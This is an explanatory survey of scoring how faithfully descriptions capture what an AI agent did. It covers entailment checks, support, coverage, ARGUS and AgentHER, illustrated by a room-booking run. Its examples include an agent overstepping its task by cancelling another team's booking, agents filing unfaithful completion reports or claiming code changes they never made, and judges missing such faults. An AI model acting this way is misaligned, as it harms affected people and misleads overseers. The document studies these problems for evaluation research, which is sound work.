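# Graded scoring of agent descriptions that are true but incomplete, mis-scoped or unsupported about intent

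## Learning from descriptions of what an agent did

In learning from descriptions, a teacher watches an artificial agent (a program or robot that takes a series of actions) and then writes in ordinary language what it did. The agent learns without scores or model answers by treating the description as an instruction it has just carried out and adjusting itself so that the same instruction would lead to the same actions again. How well this works depends on how closely the description fits what the agent did, which is a matter of degree. A description can be true but leave out something important. It can also be too broad or too detailed, or add a motive that nobody observed. Graded scoring attempts to measure these differences, whereas a plain check would return only "match" or "mismatch".

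Teaching an agent with descriptions of what it did falls somewhere between two older methods, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the teacher demonstrates the right actions, so the teacher has to know how to work the agent's controls. In reinforcement learning, the teacher or the environment returns a number, the reward, which is easy to give but carries so little information that the agent may need an enormous number of attempts. Someone who has never steered a robot can still describe what it did, for example that it walked past the dining table and stopped in a doorway.

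The word "description" has a second sense in related work. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses it to mean a statement about what is worth having, such as that blue mushrooms are bad to pick. Such a statement describes the reward rather than anything an agent did.

### The protocol and its update rule

The standard version of the procedure comes from Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*. Each round of training goes like this:

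1. The world supplies a starting state and a request x, such as directions to a room in a house.
2. The agent acts on x with its current policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given state under a given text. The result is a trajectory τ, the recorded sequence of states, actions and observations in one run. (Nguyen and colleagues call it an execution.)
3. The teacher looks at τ and writes a description d.
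4. The agent updates its policy on the pair (d, τ).

For the last step they use maximum likelihood. The agent looks for the policy π that makes the sum of

log π(a | s, d)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over every state s and the action a taken there, in every trajectory collected so far. In words: the actions that the agent took become more probable the next time it meets a text like d in states like those. The original request x does not appear in the sum at all, so a failed attempt at x goes into the training data as a correct example of d.

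In one example, the agent should have gone down a hall to a bathroom door but ended up near a pool table. The teacher's description mentions the living room and the pool table, and the agent learns the path it took as the meaning of those words. This is useful because language is made of reusable parts. An agent that should have turned right and walked to the kitchen, but gets the description "turn right, walk to the bedroom", still learns something about "turn right".

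In this scheme, the teacher describes what the agent did without praise or blame. If the teacher writes that the agent broke a plate, the agent learns how to break one on request rather than learning to avoid breaking plates.

At the start, the agent's own runs are too poor to draw useful descriptions, so Nguyen and colleagues mix the agent's policy with a second source of plausible runs (for navigation, random shortest paths through the building). The navigation agent succeeded on 32.0% of validation requests with this mixing and stayed at 0.0% without it.

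### What the update takes for granted

The pair (d, τ) is sound training data only if d could have served as a request that τ fulfils. Nguyen and colleagues call this the consistency of the teacher. Formally, the probability P_T(d | τ) that the teacher describes τ as d should lie close to P*(d | τ), the probability that d was the request, given that an optimal agent produced τ. Bayes' rule shows why that is enough. Leaving the starting state out of the notation,

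P*(τ | d) ∝ P*(τ) · P*(d | τ) ≈ P*(τ) · P_T(d | τ).

The agent has to learn the left-hand side, that is, which trajectory suits a given request. The teacher stands in for one factor on the right-hand side, and the agent's exploration has to approximate the other.

A description can be true of a run without being consistent with it, and most of the problems with true but defective descriptions come from this difference. If a robot fetches a cup and breaks a plate on the way, "Fetched the cup" is true of that run, and many people would write it. But an optimal agent asked to fetch the cup would not have broken the plate, so P*(d | τ) is close to zero for this description.

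Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method converges, but they assume a perfectly consistent teacher, which excludes one who gives true but incomplete descriptions. The proof also covers only runs of a single action and assumes an exact solution to the likelihood problem in each round of training. The agent's model must be flexible enough to represent that solution, and the descriptions must be rich enough to tell actions apart. They measure richness by σ, the smallest singular value of the table of probabilities that link descriptions to actions. After t rounds of batch training, the agent's average distribution over actions differs from the right one by at most (1/σ)·√(2 ln|A| / t), where |A| is the number of available actions. The bound therefore accounts for vague descriptions through σ, though if two actions are always described in the same words, σ is zero and the bound guarantees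 nothing.

In the 2021 experiments, the method succeeded on 31.9% of unseen navigation requests, compared with 32.0% for imitation learning and 20.5% for the better of two reinforcement-learning baselines. On a second task, editing words, the success rates were 89.0%, 93.0% and 0%, respectively. The method needed roughly five to nine times as many teacher responses as imitation learning to reach a fixed level of success.

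Nguyen and colleagues simulated the human teachers with models trained on requests written by people, each paired with a run that fulfils it. A filter discarded any description that a second model could not follow to a similar result. Because the simulated teachers learned to describe runs by learning to write requests, the experiment builds in a good part of the consistency assumption. A person asked "what did the robot do?" might write something quite different. The results are good evidence that the update rule works when the assumption roughly holds, but they don't show how often human teachers would meet it.

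*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) scores the agent by a hidden reward, which is the probability that the teacher, shown the agent's trajectory, would have written the original request x. What counts as success therefore depends on how the teacher usually describes trajectories, including what the teacher tends to leave out.

Misra and colleagues also show that learning is hard in general. Suppose a teacher labels nearly every response by a fair coin flip between two instructions, but slightly biases the coin for a single response. The agent can only search for that response. With K possible responses and T rounds, any algorithm will face some teacher of this kind for which its total shortfall against the best choices is of order √(KT). The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so K is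 far too large for such a search in any realistic task, and an agent can make progress only if the teacher's language has structure to exploit. They give an algorithm whose shortfall does not depend on K if the teacher's probabilities depend on only a few underlying dimensions and the agent already has a suitable numerical encoding of its own responses.

### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight relabelling pairs a run with an instruction that it turned out to satisfy, in place of the one the agent was given. The idea is older than the protocol above. Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017, applied it to goals such as points in space. An agent that misses its target has reached some other point, so the method stores the run a second time as a success at reaching that point.

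With spatial goals, the substitute goal can be copied from the trajectory, but goals in language need something that turns trajectories into words. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained such a describer on the episodes in which the agent had succeeded, since the given instruction correctly labels those, and then used it to relabel the failures. This agent still needs a reward to identify the successful episodes, while the agent of Nguyen and colleagues receives only descriptions.

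Cideron and colleagues also tested wrong labels. Their instructions named an object by four attributes, such as size and colour, and they swapped each attribute at random with a probability of one half. That left about one instruction in sixteen entirely correct, yet the agent did 80% as well as with perfect relabelling. This is little reassurance about human teachers, because random swaps tend to cancel out over many episodes, while the error from a teacher who always leaves out the same kind of thing does not. The describer in *HIGhER* also saw only the final state of each run, so the instruction could reflect earlier events only through traces left at the end.

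Recent systems hand the describing to large pretrained models. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, work with robots that act on camera images and a written command. A robot with the command to put a green container in a bowl puts the tape in the bowl instead, and a vision-language model relabels the run as "put the tape in the bowl". Xu and colleagues warn that such a model will usually come up with some instruction even when the robot only moved by accident. They therefore let it answer that nothing meaningful happened, and add a second query that rates each run against the new instruction as 1, 0 or 0.5. (The 0.5 stands for an outcome the model could not make out. It is not credit for a half-true label.)

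*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the same likelihood update as the 2021 protocol to navigation, alongside corrections from an expert. It weights each pair of text and path by an automatic estimate of how well the two agree. The prompt includes one human-written instruction with its path, to keep the model's text close to human commands in tone and level of detail.

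*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) defines the standard for software agents that browse the web and call tools. An agent that looked through seven suppliers and found one just over the price limit has failed its task, but it has carried out a good price comparison, and that can become the new goal. A new goal is valid if the agent's observations support every factual claim it implies, and if two separate language models are each sufficiently confident that the run successfully demonstrates it. The definition doesn't require the goal to mention anything else the agent did. That is reasonable for a goal, since people leave nearly everything unsaid when they make requests, but much less reasonable as a standard for an account of what happened.

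### A booked room

Someone asks an office agent to book a room for Tuesday. The log of the run reads:

- e1: opens the calendar
- e2: searches for rooms
- e3: finds none free
- e4: cancels another team's booking of Room B
- e5: books Room B
- e6: invites five colleagues

Each line is an *event*, a unit made by splitting the trajectory for scoring. Someone else might split e5 into eight clicks, or combine e1 to e3 into a single failed search. A *claim* is a unit made by splitting a description, small enough to check on its own. "Booked Room B and invited five colleagues" contains two claims.

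One text *entails* another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. When the log is written out as text, a checker can classify any claim as entailed by the log, contradicted by it or undetermined. This log entails that the agent made a booking and contradicts the claim that its search found a free room. It leaves undetermined whether the other team minded.

*Support* is the share of a description's claims that the trajectory confirms, which corresponds to precision in information retrieval. *Coverage* is the share of the trajectory's events that the description mentions or implies, which corresponds to recall. Coverage can be weighted so that a cancelled booking counts for more than an opened calendar.

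Now suppose that four teachers describe the run:

- (A) "booked Room B and invited five colleagues"
- (B) "organised the team's week"
- (C) "clicked Confirm twice"
- (D) "cancelled the other team's booking because their meeting mattered less"

Both of A's claims are true, but it omits e4, the cancellation, which the team that lost its room would probably call the main thing that happened. The cancellation is a *side effect*, a change the agent caused that the task did not call for. (The invitations also go beyond the literal request, though most people would count them as part of arranging a meeting.) A also omits e1 to e3. Hardly anyone would miss the opening of the calendar, but without e3 a reader will naturally assume that Room B was free. Like "fetched the cup", A is true as an account but fails as a request, because an agent that booked rooms properly would not have responded to it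 with this run.

B has the wrong scope because it covers a week, while the agent arranged only one meeting on one day. Scope is easy to confuse with the *level of description*, which is how fine or coarse an account is, from single clicks up to overall purpose. A coarse description isn't necessarily faulty. "Arranged a room for Tuesday" is about as coarse as B and covers only what the agent did, though it also omits the cancellation.

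C is too fine-grained. Suppose the calendar program requires one click to confirm the cancellation and another to confirm the booking. C is then true and identifies the two most important moments, but it leaves out what the agent confirmed, so it would also fit a run that deleted two files.

Unlike A, D reports the cancellation openly, but it also gives a reason. That reason is an *intent claim*, a statement about why the agent acted or what it was trying to do, and nothing in the log supports it. The agent does not look up what the other meeting was about or compare it with its own in any of the six events. It may have picked Room B because Room B came first in the list. D makes two unsupported claims, that the other meeting mattered less and that this was the agent's reason. Even if the other team's diary confirmed the first, the second would still be a guess.

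## What a match-or-mismatch check lets through and throws away

A match-or-mismatch check takes a trajectory and a description and returns yes or no. The answer usually decides whether the pair enters the training data. A description that passes then counts as a fully correct label, while one that fails is discarded along with everything it got right. The errors this causes depend on how the check defines a match, as the example of the booked room shows.

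### Three definitions of a match

If a description passes whenever the log entails it, which is the obvious definition of a match, then anything that follows from a passing description also passes. If the log entails "cancelled another team's booking and booked Room B", it also entails "booked Room B", "used the calendar" and "did something". All four pass equally, so a teacher (or a model trained to write descriptions that pass) is safest saying as little as possible.

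Requiring the description to entail the log as well, so that the two are equivalent, would rule out omissions. It would also rule out nearly every description anyone would want to write, since the point of a description is to be shorter than the log. Someone could squeeze all six events of the room booking into one sentence, and that sentence would pass against the six-line log. Against a log of the same run that recorded every click, it would fail. (Entailment in both directions becomes much more useful when a scorer measures how much of each text the other supports, rather than demanding all of it.)

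The remaining option is to calculate a score and set a cutoff. A common choice is the harmonic mean of support and coverage,

2 × support × coverage / (support + coverage),

which is high only if both are high. With a cutoff of 0.5 for this score, the four descriptions do as follows:

| Description | Log entails it | Equivalent to the log | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "booked Room B and invited five colleagues" | pass | fail | 0.50, pass |
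| B: "organised the team's week" | fail | fail | 0, fail |
| C: "clicked Confirm twice" | pass | fail | 0, fail |
| D: "cancelled the other team's booking because their meeting mattered less" | fail | fail | 0.22, fail |

Both of A's claims are true, and they cover two of the six events, so its support is 1 and its coverage is 1/3. Only one of D's three claims, the cancellation, matches the log, so its support is 1/3 and its coverage is 1/6. B has no support. C is true but mentions none of the six events, so it also scores 0, even though B claims far too much and C claims hardly anything.

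Description A does best, even though it leaves out the cancellation. D, the only description that mentions the cancellation, fails every test because its made-up reason makes the whole sentence count as a mismatch. The agent therefore never gets to connect the word "cancelled" with what it did.

Careful descriptions have the same problem. Suppose one teacher writes "opened the calendar, searched for rooms, found none free, booked Room B and invited five colleagues". All five claims are true, and they cover five of the six events. Another teacher writes "opened the calendar, found no free rooms, cancelled another team's booking of Room B, booked it, invited five colleagues and notified the other team". This covers all six events, since finding no free rooms implies a search, but the log contains no notification, so only five of the six claims hold. Support and coverage have swapped values,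 so both descriptions score 10/11, or about 0.91, and no cutoff can separate them. Yet someone who reads the first doesn't know that another team lost its room, while someone who reads the second knows this but wrongly believes that the team was notified. A different formula would separate these two descriptions but give other pairs the same score.

### AgentHER's filter

AgentHER, Ding's system for turning failed runs of software agents into training data, relies on an entailment test. A detector first gives each failed run a severity weight between 0 and 1. Runs with a weight below 0.3, such as those in which the agent made up observations, are dropped. The next step lists what the agent achieved and observed. From this list, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes a new request that the run would fulfil perfectly and gives a confidence score. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B then gives its own confidence score,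 based on the new request and the full trajectory. The pair goes into the training data if both scores are at least 0.5. GPT-4o mini gets up to three attempts. If all of them fail, the published algorithm can still keep a request that GPT-4o mini scored at 0.4 or higher, without the second model's approval.

Qwen's instructions have the same gap as the definition of a valid goal, because they cover only the claims in the request and not the events it leaves out. The severity weight, which scales how much the pair counts in training, can't make up for this. The detector sets it before the new request exists, so it reflects how badly the original run went wrong and not how well the new request fits.

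Ding prints two examples of accepted pairs, and one of them shows what can slip through. An agent had to list a user's open issues (bug reports and to-do items) on GitLab, a site for hosting code, that had gone without an update for 30 days. It retrieved all 11 open issues, filtered them down to the eight with recent updates, and answered that there were eight open issues and none was out of date. The new request is to list all the user's open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because the agent had indeed retrieved 11 issues with those details. But the agent's answer covers only eight, after a filter that the new request gives no reason to apply. An agent trained on this pair learns to leave some issues out when someone asks for all of them. (The log also implies that three issues were out of date, so the agent got the original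 question wrong. The detector recorded that no issue met the condition, called the failure minor and gave the run a weight of 0.82.)

The other example began as a search for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with vegan menus, open on Sundays after 9 pm. It became a search for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. According to the printed rationale, the run satisfies the conditions missing from the new request "vacuously". Hindsight relabelling works by weakening a goal until the run meets it, but a description as weak as "did something" passes an entailment test in the same way. GPT-4o mini is instructed to match the complexity of the original request, which keeps the new one from becoming trivial. Qwen can't check this because it isn't given the original request.

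The filter works well by its own standard. Three doctoral students rated a sample of 200 pairs from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of popular kinds of website. They judged 97.1% of the accepted pairs valid (n = 137), but also 38.7% of the rejected pairs (n = 31). The filter therefore threw away a good deal of usable data, though with so few rejected pairs, the true share of valid ones among them could be anywhere from about 24% to 56%.

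Qwen's veto looks even more wasteful. GPT-4o mini alone accepted 169 of the 200 pairs, of which 94.1% were valid. If the 137 pairs are a subset of these, as the design implies, the veto removed 32 pairs, and 26 of them were valid. That may be a fair price when failed runs are plentiful. (The ratings for a second benchmark, ToolBench, are similar, but no whole number of pairs gives the 35.8% that Ding reports for 32 rejected ones.)

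None of these ratings measure omissions. According to the appendix, the students judged whether the trajectory was a "correct and complete demonstration of the hindsight prompt". A run is "complete" in this sense if it does everything in the prompt, even if it also does things the prompt leaves out. The students saw the whole trajectory, so a strict student could have called a run with a cancelled booking incorrect, but they weren't asked to look for omissions.

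The filter also helps in training. The small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 26.5% of held-out WebArena tasks after training with the full system. With the confidence cutoff set to zero, the share of invalid labels rose from 2.9% to 15.0%, and success fell to 22.3%. However, training on successful runs alone gave 17.8%, and a version of the system that paired the failed runs with random requests still reached 20.4%. Nearly a third of the full system's gain over training on successful runs alone therefore remains even when the requests are unrelated to the runs. Since success rates can rise even with wrong labels, they probably can't be used to detect incomplete ones.

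### Confidence and completeness

Confidence here is the probability that a judge model's yes-or-no verdict is correct, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a better description than 0.6. A judge can assign 99% probability to the claim that the agent booked Room B and invited five colleagues, regardless of the four events the description omits. A cutoff of 0.5 accepts descriptions that are more likely valid than not, even if they are less than half complete.

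In fact, confidence tends to fall as a description becomes more complete. A description is true only if all its claims are, so adding a claim can never make it more probable. If a judge is 95% sure of each claim, and its errors are independent, it should be about 90% sure of a description with two claims and 74% sure of one with six. Picking the description with the highest confidence therefore favours short and vague ones. (AgentHER is a little ambiguous here. GPT-4o mini has to give a number "reflecting relabeling quality", and it is up to the model what quality includes.)

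A judge's findings also depend heavily on what it reads and what it has to check. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this on a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each case correctly, and a program then inserts one fault into a copy of the run, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Each faulty run therefore has a correct twin, and the test compares how often a judge flags each. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, read only the customer's request and the final reply. For the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged their correct twins exactly as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

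The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs when it was instructed to check every step. When it was given every step but only had to judge the reply, the gap in flag rates between faulty and correct runs shrank from 100 percentage points to 69. AgentHER's second judge similarly receives the whole trajectory but only has to check the new request. It may well detect a cancelled booking, but probably less often than a judge instructed to look for one.

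A judge whose confidence is well calibrated on average can still miss most faults of one kind. Mohammadi found that the step-checking judge's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average. Yet this judge missed 41 of the 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise.

### Similarity scores

Another way to get a graded number is to measure how similar the description is to the record. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

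Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, applied this to pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description. They drew on 24,014 pull requests by coding agents and 5,081 by people, and compared each description with the lines of code added or deleted. With CodeBERT, an embedding model for code and text, the mean similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. The scores varied little, and half of the agents' scores lay between 0.914 and 0.961.

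Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that the descriptions are generally coherent with the code. The scores can't show this without a baseline, such as the similarity between a description and somebody else's code, and Ogenrwot and Businge report none. A related model, GraphCodeBERT, gave means of 0.825 and 0.782, so a score of 0.93 can't be interpreted the same way across models.

Omissions are hard to detect with any score of this kind, because a description that leaves out one change is still about the same subject. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked a different embedding model against human labels for 600 pull requests by coding agents. Of the descriptions the model flagged as inconsistent, annotators had labeled only 8.3% as misaligned. The model flagged 60% of the full set of 23,247 pull requests.

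Their own score did better, with 74.2% of its flags correct and 54.8% of the misaligned descriptions found. It is a weighted sum of three signals:

- whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code (weight 0.3)
- whether the kinds of file it mentions are among those changed (0.4)
- whether its wording fits the type of task (0.3)

The check flags a description as inconsistent if its total score is below 0.61. A description that gets the file types completely wrong, for example by claiming new tests when no test file changed, can score at most 0.6, so it is flagged. A description that is far too short for the size of the change but has no other faults scores 0.7 and passes.

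The labels behind the cutoff are lenient in the same way. Annotators could call a description "partially aligned", but Gong and colleagues counted those descriptions as aligned in the yes-or-no analysis. On this definition, only 1.7% of the pull requests were inconsistent. Of the 432 partially or fully misaligned descriptions they sorted by type, 22.0% left out significant changes and 45.4% claimed changes that weren't in the code. The agents were describing changes they had made themselves. A teacher who watches from outside might make different mistakes, but those would be just as hard to tell apart from the scores.

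### Where a yes-or-no check is enough

Binary checks are cheap. AgentHER processed 3,000 failed runs in 26 minutes for $2.98. A narrow question is also easier to answer consistently, which makes the labels usable for training.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *MCAIR* that a narrow check can be useful. For each final report an agent writes about its own work, they judge only whether the agent completed the task as required and whether the report claims or strongly implies that it did. A report is unfaithful only if it claims or strongly implies a completion that didn't happen. They used these labels to train a detector that monitors the agent's internal activations and triggers a prompt to recheck the evidence when the risk looks high. In one test, an agent under pressure to finish wrote unfaithful reports in 80.9% of its runs, and the system cut this to 19.7%.

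Under the same criterion, however, "Booked Room B" is a faithful report, because the agent completed the task and said so. The number of other bookings it cancelled doesn't matter unless the request ruled out cancelling them.

A binary check can take side effects into account. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, a run counts as successful only if the agent followed the instruction and did no harm. But a checklist drawn up before the run can't list everything that might go wrong, so *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate pass over the trajectory to look for side effects.

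Where side effects are rare, that extra work may not be worth it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) audits tasks in business software that only involved looking something up, so any change to the records was uncalled for. An agent using a command line made such changes in 9 of 465 tasks (1.9%), and one using ready-made tools did so in 2 of 466 (0.4%). Both rates are lower than the 2.9% of invalid labels in AgentHER's training data. The audit also found a case where an agent created two records when the task called for one, and the automatic binary check counted this as a success because it only tested whether a matching record existed.

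In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked experts separate questions about the success and side effects of web agents' runs. Their results imply that about 72 of 1,106 test runs, or 6.5%, had a side effect. The experts had to say whether unnecessary actions *could* lead to one, so actual damage was presumably rarer. As a judge, GPT-4o found 91.7% of these runs, but only 7.7% of its flags were correct, so it flagged roughly 860 runs. No judge model was correct in more than 14.1% of its flags. Models newer than these, which date from 2024 and early 2025, may do better, but a filter with GPT-4o's error rate would throw away most of the data to remove a few bad runs.

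A low average rate can still be misleading, because the agent learns what to do in each state separately. Suppose an office agent cancels someone else's booking in 1% of its runs, but always does so when no room is free. If the teacher describes those runs as "booked a room" and the check passes them, every example the agent has of booking a room when none is free includes a cancellation, so it learns to cancel someone else's booking in that situation.

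## Scoring support and coverage with entailment in both directions

A scorer can measure support by checking each claim in the description against the log, and coverage by checking each event in the log against the description. These scores are more detailed than a single yes or no for the whole description, but they depend heavily on how the scorer divides the two texts and on what counts as mentioning an event.

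### From verdicts to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the description into n claims.
2. Write out the trajectory as a list of m events.
3. Show a judge model the whole log and one claim at a time. The judge answers that the log entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.
4. Show the judge the whole description and one event at a time, and ask whether the description entails the event.
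5. Count the verdicts and combine them:

support = (claims that the log entails) / n

coverage = (events that the description entails) / m

The combined score is again the harmonic mean of the two, usually called F1. Each time, the judge needs one of the texts in full because a claim can rest on several events. "Took over another team's room after finding none free" follows from e3, e4 and e5 together, but not from any one of them alone.

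Two of the room-booking descriptions come out like this:

| | A: "booked Room B and invited five colleagues" | D: "cancelled the other team's booking because their meeting mattered less" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the log entails | both | the cancellation, but not the reason |
| Events that the description entails | e5, e6 | e4 |
| Support | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Coverage | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

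D scored 0.22 earlier because that calculation counted the reason as two claims. A very strict judge could give D zero, since e4 is about Room B and D never names the room.

Looking at support and coverage separately would distinguish the two careful descriptions that both scored 0.91 earlier. It wouldn't distinguish A, which covers e5 and e6, from "cancelled another team's booking of Room B and booked it", which covers e4 and e5. Both have the same support, coverage and F1, even though A leaves out the cancellation.

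A has higher support and higher coverage than D, so any formula that rises with both will rank A above D, however it balances them. The order can change only if the events have unequal weights and the cancellation counts for much more than the others.

F1 treats support and coverage alike, but an invented claim and a missing event may not do equal harm. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) studied programs that answer questions about long videos by finding the relevant moment and looking at frames from it. Removing three quarters of those frames barely lowered accuracy, but replacing them with plausible frames from elsewhere in the same video lowered it more clearly. False evidence was therefore worse than missing evidence for these programs. This is only weak evidence about training on descriptions, where an omission can teach an agent to cancel other people's bookings.

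### ARGUS

In *ARGUS*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025) apply a detailed version of this two-way check to video captioning. They compare a model's caption with a much longer reference caption that people wrote or corrected. The reference serves as the log, and both captions are split into sentences. They tested 23 models on 500 videos averaging 26 seconds, and each video required about 19 sentence checks.

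GPT-4o acts as the judge. It reads both captions and attaches three labels to each sentence of the model's caption:

- a type, which is *summary*, *visual description* or *dynamic action*
- a verdict, which is *entailed*, *contradictory* or *undetermined*
- the line of the reference that supports the sentence, if there is one

From these labels, the method builds a table of costs. The entry C(i, j) is the cost of matching sentence i of the model's caption with line j of the reference:

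- If the reference does not entail the sentence, the cost is 1 for every line.
- If it does, and the sentence is a summary or a visual description, the cost is 0 for every line. Such sentences have no fixed place in the order of events.
- If the sentence is an entailed action, the cost is 0 for the line that supports it and 1 for every other line.

The method also adds a penalty of λ = 0.1 for each pair of entailed actions in the wrong order. To find the cheapest matching, it fills in a second table, where T(i, j) is the lowest total found for the first i sentences if sentence i goes with line j:

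T(i, j) = C(i, j) + min over h of [T(i − 1, h) + λ × (earlier actions matched to a line after j)]

Here h is the line for the previous sentence, and the penalty applies only if sentence i is itself an entailed action. An action so far out of place that it clashes with more than ten others would collect a penalty above 1. It is then cheaper to match that action with the wrong line for a cost of 1, so misplacing an action never has to cost more than inventing one. (The table keeps only one matching per cell, although later penalties depend on the whole matching, so the result isn't guaranteed to be the cheapest.)

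Longer captions have more chances to go wrong, so Rawal and colleagues divide by the largest cost they consider possible. With n sentences, of which k are entailed actions, the score is

hallucination cost = 100 × (lowest total) / [(n − k) + λ × k(k − 1)/2]

The second term in the denominator is the penalty for putting all k actions in reverse order. The omission penalty uses the same formula with the two texts swapped, so the judge checks each line of the reference against the model's caption and counts a line as an omission if the caption doesn't entail it.

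Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each scored about 44, and the worst model, InternVL2 with 4 billion parameters, scored 80. Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, at around 60. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an open model, nearly matched GPT-4o on hallucination with 45, but had an omission cost of 85. It mostly avoided mistakes by leaving things out, which a score for support alone would have rewarded.

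Hallucination and omission had a correlation of 0.65 across all the models, so models that hallucinated less also tended to omit less. Caption length had almost no correlation with omission (0.09). In a smaller test on 50 videos, omissions became rarer as models were given more frames, while the effect on hallucination was mixed.

The finding that models omit more than they invent depends partly on the references, which average 477 words for less than half a minute of video. Shorter references would contain fewer details to omit, so the omission costs would fall. They would also support fewer of the details in a model's caption, so the hallucination costs would probably rise.

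Rawal and colleagues tested the commercial models in February 2025. In 2026, *Beneath the Scores* ran the same test on five open systems, some of them newer. Their hallucination costs ranged from 51 to 66, but their omission costs barely differed, all falling between 81 and 84.

Rawal and colleagues also tried four other judge models on 50 of the videos. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the others' at 0.92 to 0.97. The lowest correlation between any two judges was 0.86, high enough that the choice of judge probably wouldn't change which captioning models look good or bad.

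### Short descriptions break the formula

A teacher's description of an agent is usually short and consists mainly of actions. The ARGUS formula works badly for such texts, as the room booking shows:

| Description | Lowest total | Denominator | Hallucination cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Booked Room B and invited five colleagues." | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| "Booked Room B. Invited five colleagues." | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
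| "Invited five colleagues. Booked Room B." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| "Organised the team's week." | 1 | 1 | 100 |

One true action on its own has no score, because the formula divides zero by zero. Two true actions in the wrong order get the worst possible score, the same as an unsupported claim.

This happens because entailed actions are excluded from the term n − k and count only through the order term. They add less than k to the denominator until there are 21 of them. A caption with one invented sentence and two true actions in the right order therefore has a cost of 1/1.1, or 91%. If the two true sentences are visual descriptions instead, the cost is 1/3, or 33%.

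The omission cost has the same problem. Description A, written as two sentences, leaves out four of the six events (67%), but its omission cost is 4/4.1, or 98%. This matters less for the videos, because the references are long and only about a third of their sentences describe actions.

A scorer for agents could use plain support and coverage and count order mistakes separately. In the original tests, order penalties made up no more than about 4% of any model's total penalty, so the main score would lose little without them. But order can still matter in an account of what an agent did, because asking the other team before cancelling their booking is quite different from asking afterwards.

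Vague sentences cause a different problem. An entailed summary adds no penalty, however vague it is, but still increases the denominator. If two of a caption's four sentences are false and the other two are true visual descriptions, the hallucination cost is 50. Adding four sentences like "the video shows a person doing something" lowers it to 25.

Plain support has this weakness too. If D also said that the agent had used the calendar and changed a booking, its support would rise from 1/2 to 3/4 without telling the reader anything new. F1 would rise only from 0.25 to 0.27, because coverage would stay at 1/6. Scoring omissions therefore limits how much padding can raise the score, which matters when caption scores are used as a training signal.

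### When an event counts as omitted

ARGUS counts a line of the reference as omitted unless the model's caption entails all of it. *NOAH* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) uses a much looser rule, instructing the judge to call an event omitted only if the caption neither mentions nor implies any of its actions. If a person in an event wipes, measures and rolls paper, a caption that mentions only the rolling counts as covering the whole event. If the caption mentions an action but gets the person or object wrong, the judge records a hallucination instead of an omission.

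The choice of rule can affect the score more than the quality of the description does. Suppose an event consists of q actions and a description mentions each one independently with probability p. The event counts as covered with probability p^q if the rule requires every action to appear, and with probability 1 − (1 − p)^q if one is enough. For q = 3 and p = 0.6, these probabilities are 22% and 94% respectively.

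Larger events therefore lower coverage under the strict rule and raise it under the loose one. Someone might reasonably write e4 and e5 as one event, in which the agent cancels another team's booking of Room B and takes the room. Under the loose rule, "booked Room B" covers this event, so omitting the cancellation no longer affects the score.

The rule suits Lee and colleagues' own purpose, which was to test whether models leave out whole scenes that don't fit a video's story. They inserted clips from other videos into 1,000 originals, varying the clip and its position to make 9,000 test videos. GPT-4o omitted 40.1% of the inserted scenes but only 26.3% of the original events. Some other models showed no such difference.

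Lee and colleagues also compared two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The overall correlation between their scores was above 0.98, but the scores themselves could be far apart. GPT-4o scored a model called Video-LLaVA as omitting 78.2% of the original events, while Gemini's figure was 60.4%. Such a gap hardly matters for a ranking, but if descriptions have to reach a fixed cutoff to enter the training data, a change of judge could let in many more of them.

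### The size of the units

Liu and Wan (2023), in *Models See Hallucinations*, had three graduate students mark factual errors in captions for 300 videos. Of the paragraphs, 87.8% contained at least one error, and so did 57.0% of the sentences, but the students marked only 15.2% of the words as wrong. These figures all describe the same captions. (They concern support only, since the students ignored omissions.)

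Much newer models show a similar spread. In *VidOmni-Bench*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) found at least one incorrect sentence in 91.1% of the captions by Gemini 3 Flash, but on average only 24.1% of the sentences in a caption were incorrect. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts captions or sentences.

The same thing happens to coverage when the log of the room booking changes. Description A and the agent's run stay the same in every row of this table:

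| How the log divides the run | Events | A's coverage | A's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 to e3 form one failed search | 4 | 2/4 | 0.67 |
| the original six events | 6 | 2/6 | 0.50 |
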